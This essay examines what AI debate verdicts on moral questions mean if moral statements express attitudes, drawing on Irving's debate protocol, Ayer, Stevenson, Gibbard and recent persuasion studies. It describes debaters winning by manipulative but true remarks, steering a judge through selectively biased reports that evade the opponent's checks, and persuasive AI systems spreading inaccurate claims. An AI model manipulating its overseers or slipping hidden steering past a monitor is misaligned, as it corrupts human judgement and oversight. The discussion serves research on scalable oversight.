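# What an AI debate verdict on a moral question is, if moral statements express attitudes

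## How an AI debate reaches a verdict, and what expressivists say a moral statement does

AI debate is a proposed way of getting trustworthy answers from AI systems that know more than their users. Two systems argue for answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and names a winner. The winning answer is the verdict, and the method's designers hope it will be correct. They meant the method for many kinds of questions, from counting prime numbers to choosing whom to interview for a job, and some of those questions are moral.

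Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers in the way that questions about prime numbers do. Expressivists hold that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. If they are right, it is unclear what a judge has done by picking the winner of a moral debate. The judge may have found something out, helped to settle a norm, or simply come to feel differently.

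### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game in five steps. Both debaters see the question. Each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The fifth step makes the game zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries only to raise its own chance of winning. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.

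Debate uses two systems because a person may not see what is wrong with a clever answer, and a second system can point out the flaw. If the supposed flaw is bogus, the first system can show that, and so on until the dispute comes down to something the judge can assess. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand. The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the weather and the price, but this should do little harm if the debaters are strong. A strong debater with a better line of argument would have used it, so the argument that did take place is evidence of how the others would have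 gone.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say it is an empirical question whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope both debaters will, at equilibrium, tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because a liar would lose.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. One debater argued for the true digit, the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time; when the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. Successful lies clustered around two digits, because this judge was easily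 persuaded that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could never point to a blank where an 8 would have a stroke. A strong liar exploited the judge's bad responses, which the experimenters could recognise as bad because every picture had a label.

### What optimal play computes

To find out what perfect debaters could achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a function H, a fast procedure that takes a question q, together with whatever the debaters have said, and returns yes or no. Without a debate the answer is just H(q). With one move, a single debater looks for a statement x that gets a yes, and the answer is yes if such a statement exists. With two moves, the first debater chooses x in the hope of a yes and the second chooses y in the hope of a no. The first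 debater wins under optimal play, meaning that each side makes its best moves against the other's best replies, exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The first debater wins if there is an opening x such that, for every reply y, the judge says yes. If every opening has at least one reply that makes the judge say no, the second debater wins. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This is believed to be far more than the judge could work out alone.

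The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can *choose* a judge such that optimal play solves the problem. The proof starts with a problem whose right answers are already fixed and picks a judge, H, to match them. This matters for moral questions because nobody picks human judges that way, and they come to the debate with whatever responses they happen to have.

A small case makes the point. Take an invented question, "Is it wrong to farm octopuses for food?", and let the first debater argue that it is. The argument for yes has a factual premise, that farmed octopuses suffer, and a moral one, that it is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste. Suppose that the first debater has only two possible openings:

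- **a**: "Farmed octopuses suffer, and it is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste."
- **b**: "Most people find octopus farms distasteful."

The second debater has only two possible replies:

- **c**: "Octopuses feel nothing."
- **d**: "What people enjoy eating counts for more."

Two judges respond to the four possible debates as follows, where "yes" means that the judge sides with the first debater.

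| Opening and reply | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, then c | yes | yes |
| a, then d | yes | no |
| b, then c | yes | yes |
| b, then d | no | no |

Before Judge 1, the first debater wins by opening with a, since neither reply brings the judge to no. (Opening with b would be a mistake, because d defeats it.) Before Judge 2, the second debater wins by replying d to either opening. The judges heard the same arguments from equally flawless players, and they differ in a single response. They disagree about whether a taste can justify the suffering, not about octopuses, since neither accepts, after a, that the animals feel nothing.

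Optimal play therefore computes what follows from the judge's responses. The formula contains H but no separate standard for whether H is right. Calling the result correct requires the further assumption that the judge's responses are correct. In the digit experiment, the labels provided a way to check that assumption. In a debate about how many primes there are below some large number, the judge ends by testing one number for primality, and no one disputes what counts as passing. In the octopus debate, the assumption would be that one of the two judges responded correctly to a followed by d, and the philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct response.

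Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define a function τ that measures how far an answer is from the truth about the world, and they specify it separately from the judge. The judge can affect which arguments the debaters may make and how they score, but not τ. A debate design is good to the extent that optimal play yields answers with low τ. In their toy version, the world is a list of features, the question asks for a number that depends on some of them, and the debaters reveal features one at a time. The optimal answers are those between two estimates that skilled debaters can lead the judge to make, so they are determined by what the judge would believe after seeing different features.

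Kovařík and Carey can still prove that such a debate favours the truth when it has at least as many rounds as there are relevant features. But their proof assumes that the judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly, so the judge's estimate equals the true value once the relevant features have been revealed. For a question such as which restaurant to visit, they suggest that τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be. Another of their examples is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, where they worry that a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. Someone would have to specify τ for that question too, and an expressivist will ask what it measures.

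More recent work takes bad responses from judges seriously but treats them all as errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) aims to show that a system trained by debate is honest enough to use in a low-stakes setting, and it defines honesty as outputting correct answers. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the people consulted in a debate as a noisy source of answers and wants a safety guarantee that holds even when they are systematically wrong. In the discussion of that work, Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a much larger computation that would follow every branch of the argument, and he warns that systematic human bias could spoil even the full computation. These worries make sense for a judge who misreads a proof. Whether they also apply to Judge 2 depends on whether there was anything for Judge 2 to get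 wrong.

One recent system avoids the issue by making the judge's moral outlook a setting. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes CHAL, a system of debating AI agents whose operator chooses an ethical system in advance. The paper's reason is that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the welfare they produce, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, can reach opposite judgments from the same facts. The setting governs, among other things, how CHAL adjudicates arguments. An operator could in effect switch from Judge 1 to Judge 2, and nothing in the debate would show which setting was right.

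### How the designers treat moral questions

In 2018, Irving and colleagues described a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. They concede that someone could trust debate in that game and still be sceptical about using it for complex moral questions. They ask whether people will be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments", and they propose experiments on moral questions with biased judges. Calling a sentiment wrong or a judge biased assumes a standard, which the paper doesn't state.

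In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) distinguish training a system to find actions that people consider good from training it to find actions that are good in some objective and universal sense. They note that people disagree about whether anything is good in the objective sense and that, whichever side is right, nobody can yet use that sense of "good" as a training target. They instead define the right answer as the one a person would give if someone had helped them notice and avoid their biases, and they had all the knowledge in the world and as long as they liked to think. Philosophers call this condition reflective equilibrium, and debate is supposed to approximate it.

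Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is clearly well defined for real people. They also expect individuals and cultures to disagree about which actions are good or bad even in reflective equilibrium. In such cases, they recommend an action that is reasonable on either view, further human deliberation, or no action. They describe debate as an amplifier that may make verdicts less biased if the judge is willing to correct a bias once someone reveals it, but worse if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed.

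The definition seems reasonable as a training target, but it has odd consequences for the octopus case. Suppose both judges reflect for as long as they like and still disagree about causing suffering for the sake of a taste. The right answer relative to Judge 1 is then the opposite of the right answer relative to Judge 2, and a debate could succeed perfectly with each of them. The definition also replaces a question about octopus farming with a question about a person. An expressivist can accept the second question, since "Judge 1 would still call it wrong after reflection" is an ordinary prediction and may well be true. But when Judge 1 called the farming wrong, they were not making a prediction about themselves.

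### Expressivism and its rivals

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* defines expressivism by two theses. The first is that moral claims express desires, emotions, approval, commitments or other states of mind that differ in kind from beliefs. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. The second thesis is that moral claims get their meaning from the states they express. An expressivist can therefore explain the sentence "Farming octopuses is wrong" by explaining what it is to be against farming octopuses, without having to mention a property of wrongness.

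The philosopher A. J. Ayer put the idea that moral statements express attitudes bluntly in 1936, when he compared "Stealing money is wrong" to "Stealing money!!" said in a tone of disapproval. His view and C. L. Stevenson's are called emotivism. According to van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015), later expressivists developed emotivism rather than rejecting it. They were more specific about the attitude. Allan Gibbard, for example, first proposed that it was the acceptance of norms, and later that it was a state like planning. Many later expressivists are also quasi-realists, who try to justify the ordinary ways of talking about morality. These include calling moral claims true, which they defend with the help of a modest account of truth.

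People often confuse expressivism with subjectivism, which also ties moral claims to attitudes. On the simplest subjectivist view, "Farming octopuses is wrong" means "I disapprove of farming octopuses", a report that is true if the speaker does disapprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* illustrates the difference by comparing saying that you dislike something with booing it. Both express dislike, but booing does so without stating that anyone has it. The early expressivists thought that moral language works somewhat like booing.

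Stevenson objected that if moral claims were reports of the speaker's attitudes, two people who clash over torture would each be describing their own minds. Both could be speaking truly, so they would not be disagreeing. He also objected that introspection or a popular vote could then settle moral questions. If a subjectivist ran the octopus debate, the debaters would be arguing about the psychology of whoever asked the question, which a good questionnaire might reveal better than a debate. An expressivist can say instead that the debaters are opposed because one is for something and the other is against it. Realists reasonably question whether that is enough to make it a disagreement.

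Error theorists agree with subjectivists that moral claims describe something, but they think the descriptions are never true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares them with atheists, who grant that "God loves you" is meant as a statement of fact but hold that nothing in the world makes it true. For an error theorist, "Farming octopuses is wrong" attributes to the farming a property that nothing has. A verdict for the first debater would then be a mistake, whichever judge gave it and however well the debaters argued.

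Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this as common ground among realists and adds that some accounts require more, for instance that the facts be independent of human thought and practice. This stronger version contrasts most sharply with expressivism. To borrow an example from the encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism, a diamond is made of carbon even if everyone believes otherwise, whereas its price depends on what people think it is worth. Realists in the stronger sense hold that the wrongness of an action, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what anyone believes.

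For such a realist, the verdict in a moral debate is evidence about an independent fact, much as a jury's verdict is evidence about who fired the shot. The quality of that evidence depends on the judge. If Judge 1 and Judge 2 give opposite responses to a followed by d, at least one of them is wrong, and a realist will want to know which and why. Realists commonly attribute moral disagreements to ignorance of non-moral facts or to distortion by emotion and self-interest, and a well-run debate might be rather good at exposing both. The realist would still have to show that the judge's moral responses are sensitive to moral facts, but realists already need to show this for human moral judgment generally.

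Expressivists and realists can agree about the factual premise. Whether farmed octopuses suffer is a question for zoologists. A judge can be mistaken about it, and a debate may correct the mistake. On the moral premise, the expressivist says that the two judges have different attitudes to making an animal suffer for the sake of taste, and that this difference alone doesn't mean either has misreported anything.

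## The emotivist view: the debate settles facts, and the rest is influence on the judge

If Judge 1 and Judge 2 differ only in attitude, and neither is mistaken, it is hard to see what the debaters were arguing about. On the emotivist view, they were mostly arguing about facts, in this case facts about octopuses. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), even claimed that people never really dispute questions of value.

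### Ayer on what people argue about

Ayer came to this claim through an objection from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that subjectivism leaves two people who clash over a moral question with nothing to dispute. Moore thought people obviously do dispute such questions, so he rejected subjectivism. His argument seems to count against emotivism too, because two people who are merely voicing feelings can't contradict each other either. Ayer admitted that they can't, but replied that Moore was wrong about what people are doing when they seem to dispute about values.

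Ayer thought that people in a moral dispute are really arguing about facts. They say their opponent has misread someone's motive or misjudged the effects of an action. They hope that once the opponent accepts the facts, he will share their attitude. He usually does, because people mostly argue with others who had a similar moral education. When he doesn't, they stop arguing. They may say that he has an undeveloped moral sense, but for Ayer this only means that he has different values. They may also feel sure that their own values are superior, but that is another value judgement, and they have no argument for it.

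This still leaves a good deal to argue about. If someone disapproves of every action of a certain type, an opponent can try to show that a particular action is of that type, which is a question of fact. The opponent can also point out that, to be consistent with their own principles, the person must react in a certain way. Ayer challenged doubters to construct even an imaginary argument about value that did not reduce to a question of logic or fact.

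The octopus debate is a fair test of Ayer's challenge. Judge 2 accepts that the animals suffer but lets people's enjoyment outweigh their suffering. The first debater might ask whether Judge 2 would accept the same treatment of dogs for the sake of a popular dish. If Judge 2 would not, the debater has found a tension between two of the judge's attitudes, and Ayer would count that as a point of logic. But Judge 2 can remove the tension by opposing octopus farms, by accepting the same treatment of dogs, or by caring about some difference between the animals. These options are equally consistent, so a debater who presses for the first has gone beyond what Ayer calls argument. His challenge survives at least this attempt to meet it.

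### Stevenson on disagreement in attitude

Ayer's account awkwardly implies that two people who know everything about octopus farms, but still quarrel over whether to allow them, are not disagreeing. Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), avoided this by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when one believes something and the other disbelieves it. They disagree in attitude (in 1937 he wrote "interest") when one is for a thing, the other is against it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged.

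His example is a couple planning an evening out. One wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. They disagree, though they need not disagree about any fact. If they are sensible enough not to just shout, they will offer reasons. One mentions that a Greta Garbo film is showing, hoping that the other, who admires Garbo, will want to see it. The other answers that Toscanini is conducting. Each reason is a fact that anyone could check, offered to change what the other person wants.

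Stevenson concluded that evidence can end a disagreement in attitude when the disagreement rests on different beliefs. Even then, he thought, the evidence does not support a moral claim the way it supports a scientific one. If someone says "Close the door" and adds "We'll catch cold", the second remark states a fact that may make the hearer want to close the door, but it is not evidence that the first remark is true.

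Some disagreements do not rest on beliefs. Stevenson imagines two people arguing about whether public relief for the unemployed would be a good thing. They have discovered all its consequences, but one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, so more evidence will not bring them to agree. Ayer would say they can only stop or trade insults. Stevenson thought the sympathetic one could still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other came to feel differently. He called this a persuasive rather than a rational method, and saw no reason to scorn it. He thought people's characters grow through such contact with others.

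AI debate does not quite fit Stevenson's definition of disagreement. The two debaters need not have any attitude to octopus farming. Training rewards each of them for winning, and a designer could swap their sides without changing anything else. The debate needs to affect only the judge's attitude, so on Stevenson's account the debaters are trying to win the judge over rather than resolve a disagreement of their own. Stevenson would add that the judge requested this influence by posing the question, since to ask whether something is good, he wrote, "is to ask for influence".

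He expected readers to object that someone who asks a moral question wants a truth to guide their attitudes, not just influence. He answered that he did not understand what such a truth would be about. Anyone who hopes debate will reveal moral truths needs to answer him, though his failure to understand them does not prove that there are none.

### What the verdict is

An emotivist can sort the moves in the octopus debate by what, if anything, could make each one correct. The remark about geese below is not in the original example.

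| Move | What could make it correct |
|---|---|
| "Farmed octopuses suffer" or "Octopuses feel nothing" | How octopuses are |
| "Most people find octopus farms distasteful" | What most people feel |
| "You already object to force-feeding geese, and this is the same sort of thing" | What the judge objects to, and whether the cases are alike in that respect |
| "It is wrong to make any animal suffer for a taste" | Nothing, since it expresses disapproval and invites the judge to share it |
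| "What people enjoy eating counts for more" | Nothing, since it expresses a preference and invites the judge to share it |

The remark about what most people feel is a factual claim that a debater might make purely for its effect. Stevenson says that people mention others' disapproval when they expect it to work, and that this disapproval is not part of the moral judgement itself. A separate difficulty for emotivists is whether attitudes can be inconsistent in the way that beliefs can. The table assumes that a judge can at least fail to apply a principle to a case that falls under it.

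When Judge 1 decides that octopus farming is wrong, the verdict therefore combines a belief that the animals suffer with disapproval of farming them, and only the belief can be true or false.

Optimal play has a clear meaning on the emotivist view. The function H, which represents the judge's responses, records which exchanges leave the judge disapproving. The first debater wins under optimal play if it can make the judge disapprove in a way that no available reply can undo. This result is worth knowing because an attitude that survives the best attempts to change it is more stable than one formed by hearing a single speech. But Judge 2's tolerance of octopus farms may be just as stable, so stability can't make either judge's attitude correct.

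The view also suggests having judges record their factual findings separately from their verdicts. Judge 1 and Judge 2 would then submit the same findings and opposite verdicts, and readers could see that further research on octopuses would not settle the disagreement. If two judges' findings differed, it would be worth holding another debate about the facts.

### Good reasons and things that merely work

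In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Stevenson broadened what counts as a reason. According to the encyclopedia article *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)*, he held that when a disagreement in attitude does not rest on one in belief, a reason can be "any statement about any matter of fact" that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* adds that Yale denied him tenure, apparently because the book concluded that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes, which was unwelcome at a time of wartime atrocities. According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare published a rival theory in 1952 to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he saw Stevenson encouraging.

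The worry is more serious for AI debate. Suppose Judge 1 loathes a politician, and the second debater mentions, truthfully, that this politician campaigns against octopus farms. Judge 1 becomes less sympathetic to the cause. The debater has stated a fact that was likely to alter an attitude, so by the 1944 definition it has given a reason, just as the first debater did by saying that octopuses suffer. Most people would call the remark about the politician an unfair trick. A human speaker might avoid it out of decency or for fear of looking bad. A system trained only to win gets the same reward for winning by the trick as for winning by a good argument, so if the trick works more often, training will favour it.

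In factual debates, Irving and colleagues hope that the opponent will correct false claims, because they think it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Here the opponent has no lie to refute, since the politician does campaign against octopus farms. The opponent can object that this fact is irrelevant, but it is unclear what an emotivist can take "irrelevant" to mean, other than that the opponent would prefer the judge not to be moved by it.

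Stevenson's distinction between rational and persuasive methods doesn't separate the influences a designer would want to allow from those a designer would want to ban. The remark about the politician is a trick, but it works by giving the judge a true belief, so it seems to count as rational. A vivid account of an octopus's last hour works largely by stirring up feeling, so it counts as persuasive, yet it may be what finally makes the judge take the animal's suffering seriously. A ban on persuasive methods would exclude the account and still allow the remark. Stevenson did not offer the distinction as a test of good and bad influence. *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)* explains that he claimed only that rational methods have limits, and that persuasion is at work even when people use those methods or try to change their own attitudes.

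His 1937 paper contains the beginnings of a better reply. Stevenson describes a munitions manufacturer who declares that war is good in order to make people approve of it. He says that calling this influence bad is an ethical judgement, which he would be willing to join in making on another occasion, but that his present job is to explain how moral words work. Later expressivists have similarly held that calling an influence manipulative is taking a moral stand, and that an expressivist can take it as firmly as anyone else. The judge can too. Judge 1 might be ashamed to learn that dislike of a politician had changed their mind about octopuses, but grateful for the vivid account. Only the remark about the politician would then be manipulative by Judge 1's own standards.

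The reply is a good defence against the charge that expressivists must treat all influences alike, but it is less clear whether it helps someone designing a debate. It does suggest a rule under which each debater may explain how the other's remarks are influencing the judge, and the judge may disregard any influence they would rather not be moved by. If judges could do this reliably, debaters would gain nothing from tricks, and training would favour influences that still work when the judge understands them. Explaining an influence to the judge would be the equivalent, for attitudes, of pointing out a flaw in an argument.

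But judges may not be able to do it reliably. Learning that a remark has biased you does not always remove the bias. The judge's standards are also attitudes, so a debater can work on those first, for example by praising gut reactions before appealing to one. The designer could fix the standards before the debate begins, but then the judge could not improve them by listening. Some judges will also see nothing wrong with letting their dislike of a politician decide the question, and by their own standards they have not been manipulated. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to impose a standard on them and defend it as a moral choice.

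A realist designer is not much better off in practice. They can say that manipulation leads judges away from the moral facts, but they can't tell which remarks do this without some independent way of knowing those facts.

### How far talking to an AI system moves people

These difficulties matter more because moral attitudes change quite easily in conversation, as Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two versions of the language model GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall welfare. The 124 people in their first experiment began by judging 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

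In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall outcome. In the other half, a similar act would do less good, so both moral outlooks reject it. Someone who rejects the harm in both halves is relying on rules, whereas someone who rejects it only when it doesn't produce the best outcome is relying on outcomes. Lyu and colleagues compared each person's answers across the two halves to estimate how much they relied on each.

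| Leaning, among people who talked to the matching model | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Towards outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Scores at the start had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so each shift was about as large as the ordinary spread between people. After two weeks, roughly 70 per cent of the shift towards rules and 80 per cent of the shift towards outcomes remained. Lyu and colleagues describe the first as decaying slightly and the second as stable, because only the first decline was statistically significant. But both shifts shrank on average, so the contrast may not mean much. The participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, although Lyu and colleagues chose the two-week gap partly to reduce this.

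The first experiment had no control group. A second, with 274 people in the United States, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a model. Compared with that group, each model again strengthened the leaning it argued for. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, including abortion rights, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based model, by strengthening people's leaning towards rules, made them less willing to vote for each of them. They found no comparable effect for the other model. These estimates cover only the effect that came from the change in people's measured leaning, and this indirect effect is harder to establish than the change itself.

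Dilemmas like these are close to the case in which Ayer thought argument could go no further, because the description fixes what will happen. Yet people changed their judgements after talking, which fits Stevenson's view better than Ayer's remark that people resort to abuse at that point. Facts and logic may still have played a part. As Lyu and colleagues point out, people may reject a harmful act because they doubt it would have the promised result, and a model could have removed such doubts. It could also have helped people apply a principle they already held.

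*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in a much larger set of experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments concerned policy positions in the United Kingdom rather than specifically moral questions. Participants rated their agreement out of 100 before and after a conversation with an AI system or a person, without being told which it was. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further towards the position being argued for than a conversation on a neutral topic did. In the first, they also moved people 6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised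 the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Hackenburg and colleagues had told their systems to persuade people with information, which sounds like Stevenson's rational method. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive. But accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had made things up. This is a problem for the part of the verdict that emotivists say can be correct, because a judge may form a new attitude based on false beliefs.

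Unlike these conversations, debate as Irving and colleagues describe it has a second debater who can challenge inaccurate claims, and its statements are short. The shortness seems to matter. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the systems to roughly the length and speed of human messages, the systems' effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than coached debaters. Such a limit reduces how much either side can move the judge, but it doesn't favor the side with the better case.

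The timing of the verdict also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their attitudes again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 did. Among them, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A debate judge gives a verdict just after the last speech, when the effect is likely to be near its peak. An emotivist can't say that the attitude the judge returns to months later is more correct, but a designer may well prefer to rely on it.

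None of this shows that the persuasion did harm. Many people would think that someone who gives more to a children's charity has changed for the better, and talking to either of Lyu and colleagues' models may have helped someone see a dilemma more clearly. The experiments measured how much people changed, and the researchers would have needed a moral standard of their own to judge whether people had improved. But a designer should be concerned that the same kind of conversation moved people towards rules or towards outcomes, depending only on how the experimenters had set up the model. Debate does better only if the contest between two sides favours one direction for a good reason, and one-sided conversations can't show whether it does.

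### Steering with true statements

The emotivist distinction between settling facts and influencing the judge would be most useful if a designer could protect the factual part of a debate and deal with influence separately. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a reason to doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. They point out that a debater usually has many ways to establish a correct answer and can choose among them for some other purpose. In their example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe can select evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

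They prove a version of this for a form of debate in which one side reports probabilities step by step and the other can challenge any report that seems inaccurate. Since honest estimates contain small errors, the rules have to tolerate small deviations. A debater can therefore shift each report slightly, in a direction that depends on some hidden matter, and still win about as often as before. These shifts accumulate, so a long debate can reveal a lot about the hidden matter even though no single report was inaccurate enough to challenge.

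The proof concerns how much information the record of the debate contains. Holland and colleagues did not test human judges, and they mention only in passing that a debater might aim to distort the judge's beliefs. The result does not cover attitudes, but the octopus debate shows why someone might extend it to them. To establish that farmed octopuses suffer, the first debater could cite measurements of stress hormones or describe how the animals die. Both could be accurate and support the same finding, but the description would probably also make Judge 2 less willing to say that enjoyment counts for more. Checking the description for accuracy would find nothing wrong, because the same statement both settles the fact and influences the judge.

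Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the opponent may also object when a series of reports leans persistently in one direction compared with the answers of a trusted source. In some debates, that source would be human judgement. For moral premises, the reports would have to be compared with how people respond when nobody is trying to influence them. A debater that kept drawing the judge away from those responses would lose, even if the judge was later glad to have changed their mind.

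## The coordination view: the verdict fixes a norm for people to share

Emotivists can explain how a debater changes a judge's attitude, but they have less to say about why a judge should want it changed. Allan Gibbard proposed an answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). People who live together run into trouble when some do things that others won't tolerate, so they have reason to coordinate their attitudes. They do much of this by discussing right and wrong. On his account, the judge of a moral debate helps settle a norm for people to share.

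### Why people discuss right and wrong

The central attitude in Gibbard's account is accepting a norm. Someone who accepts a norm against octopus farming regards it as forbidden, and expresses this by calling it wrong. Pérez Carballo and Santorio explain in *Communication for Expressivists* (2016) that Gibbard doesn't define acceptance. He expects a mature science of psychology to include it alongside belief and desire, and to use it to explain how people evolved to live in groups. They quote his view that the function of our capacity for moral judgement is "to coordinate what is in one person's head with what is in another's".

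People need to coordinate their feelings as well as their actions. If the neighbours of an octopus farm are angry and the farmer feels guilty, the farmer may apologise or close the farm, and the quarrel can end. If the farmer sees nothing to feel guilty about, each side will think the other unreasonable, and the quarrel may go on for years. Morris (1993), reviewing Gibbard's book in *On the Importance of Conversation*, reports Gibbard's view that people use conversation to decide how to live and what to feel, as well as what to believe.

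Gibbard thinks discussion aligns attitudes in two ways. One is mutual influence, as people tend to move towards the norms that those around them profess. The other is the demand for consistency. A neighbour who condemns octopus farming but buys eggs from caged hens may have to explain the difference, give up the eggs or withdraw the condemnation. Ayer treated this pressure as a matter of logic. For Gibbard it also helps a group to agree, because people who have to justify their exceptions will find it harder to keep one for everything they enjoy. A group can do all this before anyone has built an octopus farm, and so have a shared response ready if one opens.

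This explains why sensible people would let others influence them, whereas Stevenson mostly explained why speakers would try to influence others. But it doesn't favour expressivism over realism. As Morris notes, Gibbard conceded that an ability to grasp moral facts would help people coordinate just as well, if there were such facts. A realist can agree that moral talk evolved to coordinate people and add that it does so by getting them to notice the same facts.

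### Lenman on finding rules together

James Lenman, who gave an expressivist account of moral inquiry in "What Is Moral Inquiry?" (2007), thinks such inquiry resembles politics more than science. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology* (2015), he describes it as a group's attempt to find rules that all its members can accept and live by. When he says that murder is wrong, he expresses, roughly, his unwillingness to accept any set of rules for his community that permits murder. Anyone who wants to live in a moral community with him will have to engage with that unwillingness.

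Lenman's method is reflective equilibrium, which Irving and Askell also used to define the right answer to a debate. They applied it to one person at a time, whereas Lenman thinks people have to reflect together, because the rules must survive everyone's scrutiny. If Judge 1 and Judge 2 still disagree after each has reflected alone, for Lenman they haven't finished, because they lack a rule they can share.

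The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that the result of this method depends on the judgements people start with, so it is worth little unless they have some independent reason to trust those judgements. Lenman accepts the dependence but thinks only a realist should worry about it. Following Bernard Williams, he argues that people working out how to live together need to start from their own judgements, which need not be correct in some further sense. So it matters who takes part, and when a single judge decides a debate, the starting judgements belong to one person.

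Agreement alone doesn't satisfy Lenman, because there are stupid ways of reaching it. A trial by combat ends a dispute, but the better fighter wins regardless of who was wronged. He contrasts this with a boy called Ian, who at 13 bullies a classmate because he finds the classmate's reactions funny. At 15, Ian notices how much distress he caused, thinks that it matters and his amusement doesn't, and is ashamed. Lenman says that Ian has improved because he now attends to the right things. He admits that what the right things are is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks that animal pain is irrelevant would list different things, and Lenman could give them only moral arguments for changing the list.

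On this view, a verdict against octopus farming is a norm that the judge accepts and proposes for a community. The verdict is good if the judge reached it by attending to what matters and if the people who would live by it, not just the judge, could keep accepting it after reflection.

The outcome of an AI debate could also depend on which system argues better. One check is to run each debate twice, with the systems swapping sides. If the same system wins both times, the result probably reflects its skill. If the same answer wins both times, something other than a gap in skill decided it, though that might still be the judge's prejudice.

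### Why nobody flips a coin

Pérez Carballo and Santorio are sympathetic to the coordination view but think it leaves out something important. A new community that needs everyone to drive on the same side of the road can choose the side by flipping a coin. If people discussed morality only to coordinate, they could settle moral disputes that way too, but they don't.

If people avoid coin flips because they care which norm wins, they should be willing to bargain. Two friends who want to spend an evening together might eat at the diner one prefers and go to the opera the other prefers. But it would be strange for Judge 1 to accept octopus farming in return for Judge 2's opposition to the death penalty. The judges might make such a deal over how to vote, but neither would have given the other a reason to change their mind.

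For factual questions, the explanation is that people want their beliefs to match the world, and a coin flip is no guide to it. For moral questions, expressivists can't say that people want their norms to match the moral facts. Pérez Carballo and Santorio try to supply another explanation by asking what speakers must take for granted when they make moral claims to each other.

They begin with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of assertion, on which to assert something is to propose adding it to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. People can take something for granted in this sense without believing it. For example, two old friends may both know that one of them once tried to steal from the other, yet talk as if it had never happened.

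An assertion also differs from a suggestion. If someone suggests driving on the right, a listener can call it a perfectly good suggestion and still turn it down. It would be odd to call something a perfectly good assertion and then refuse to accept it. Pérez Carballo and Santorio take it as an observed fact that moral claims resemble assertions in this respect.

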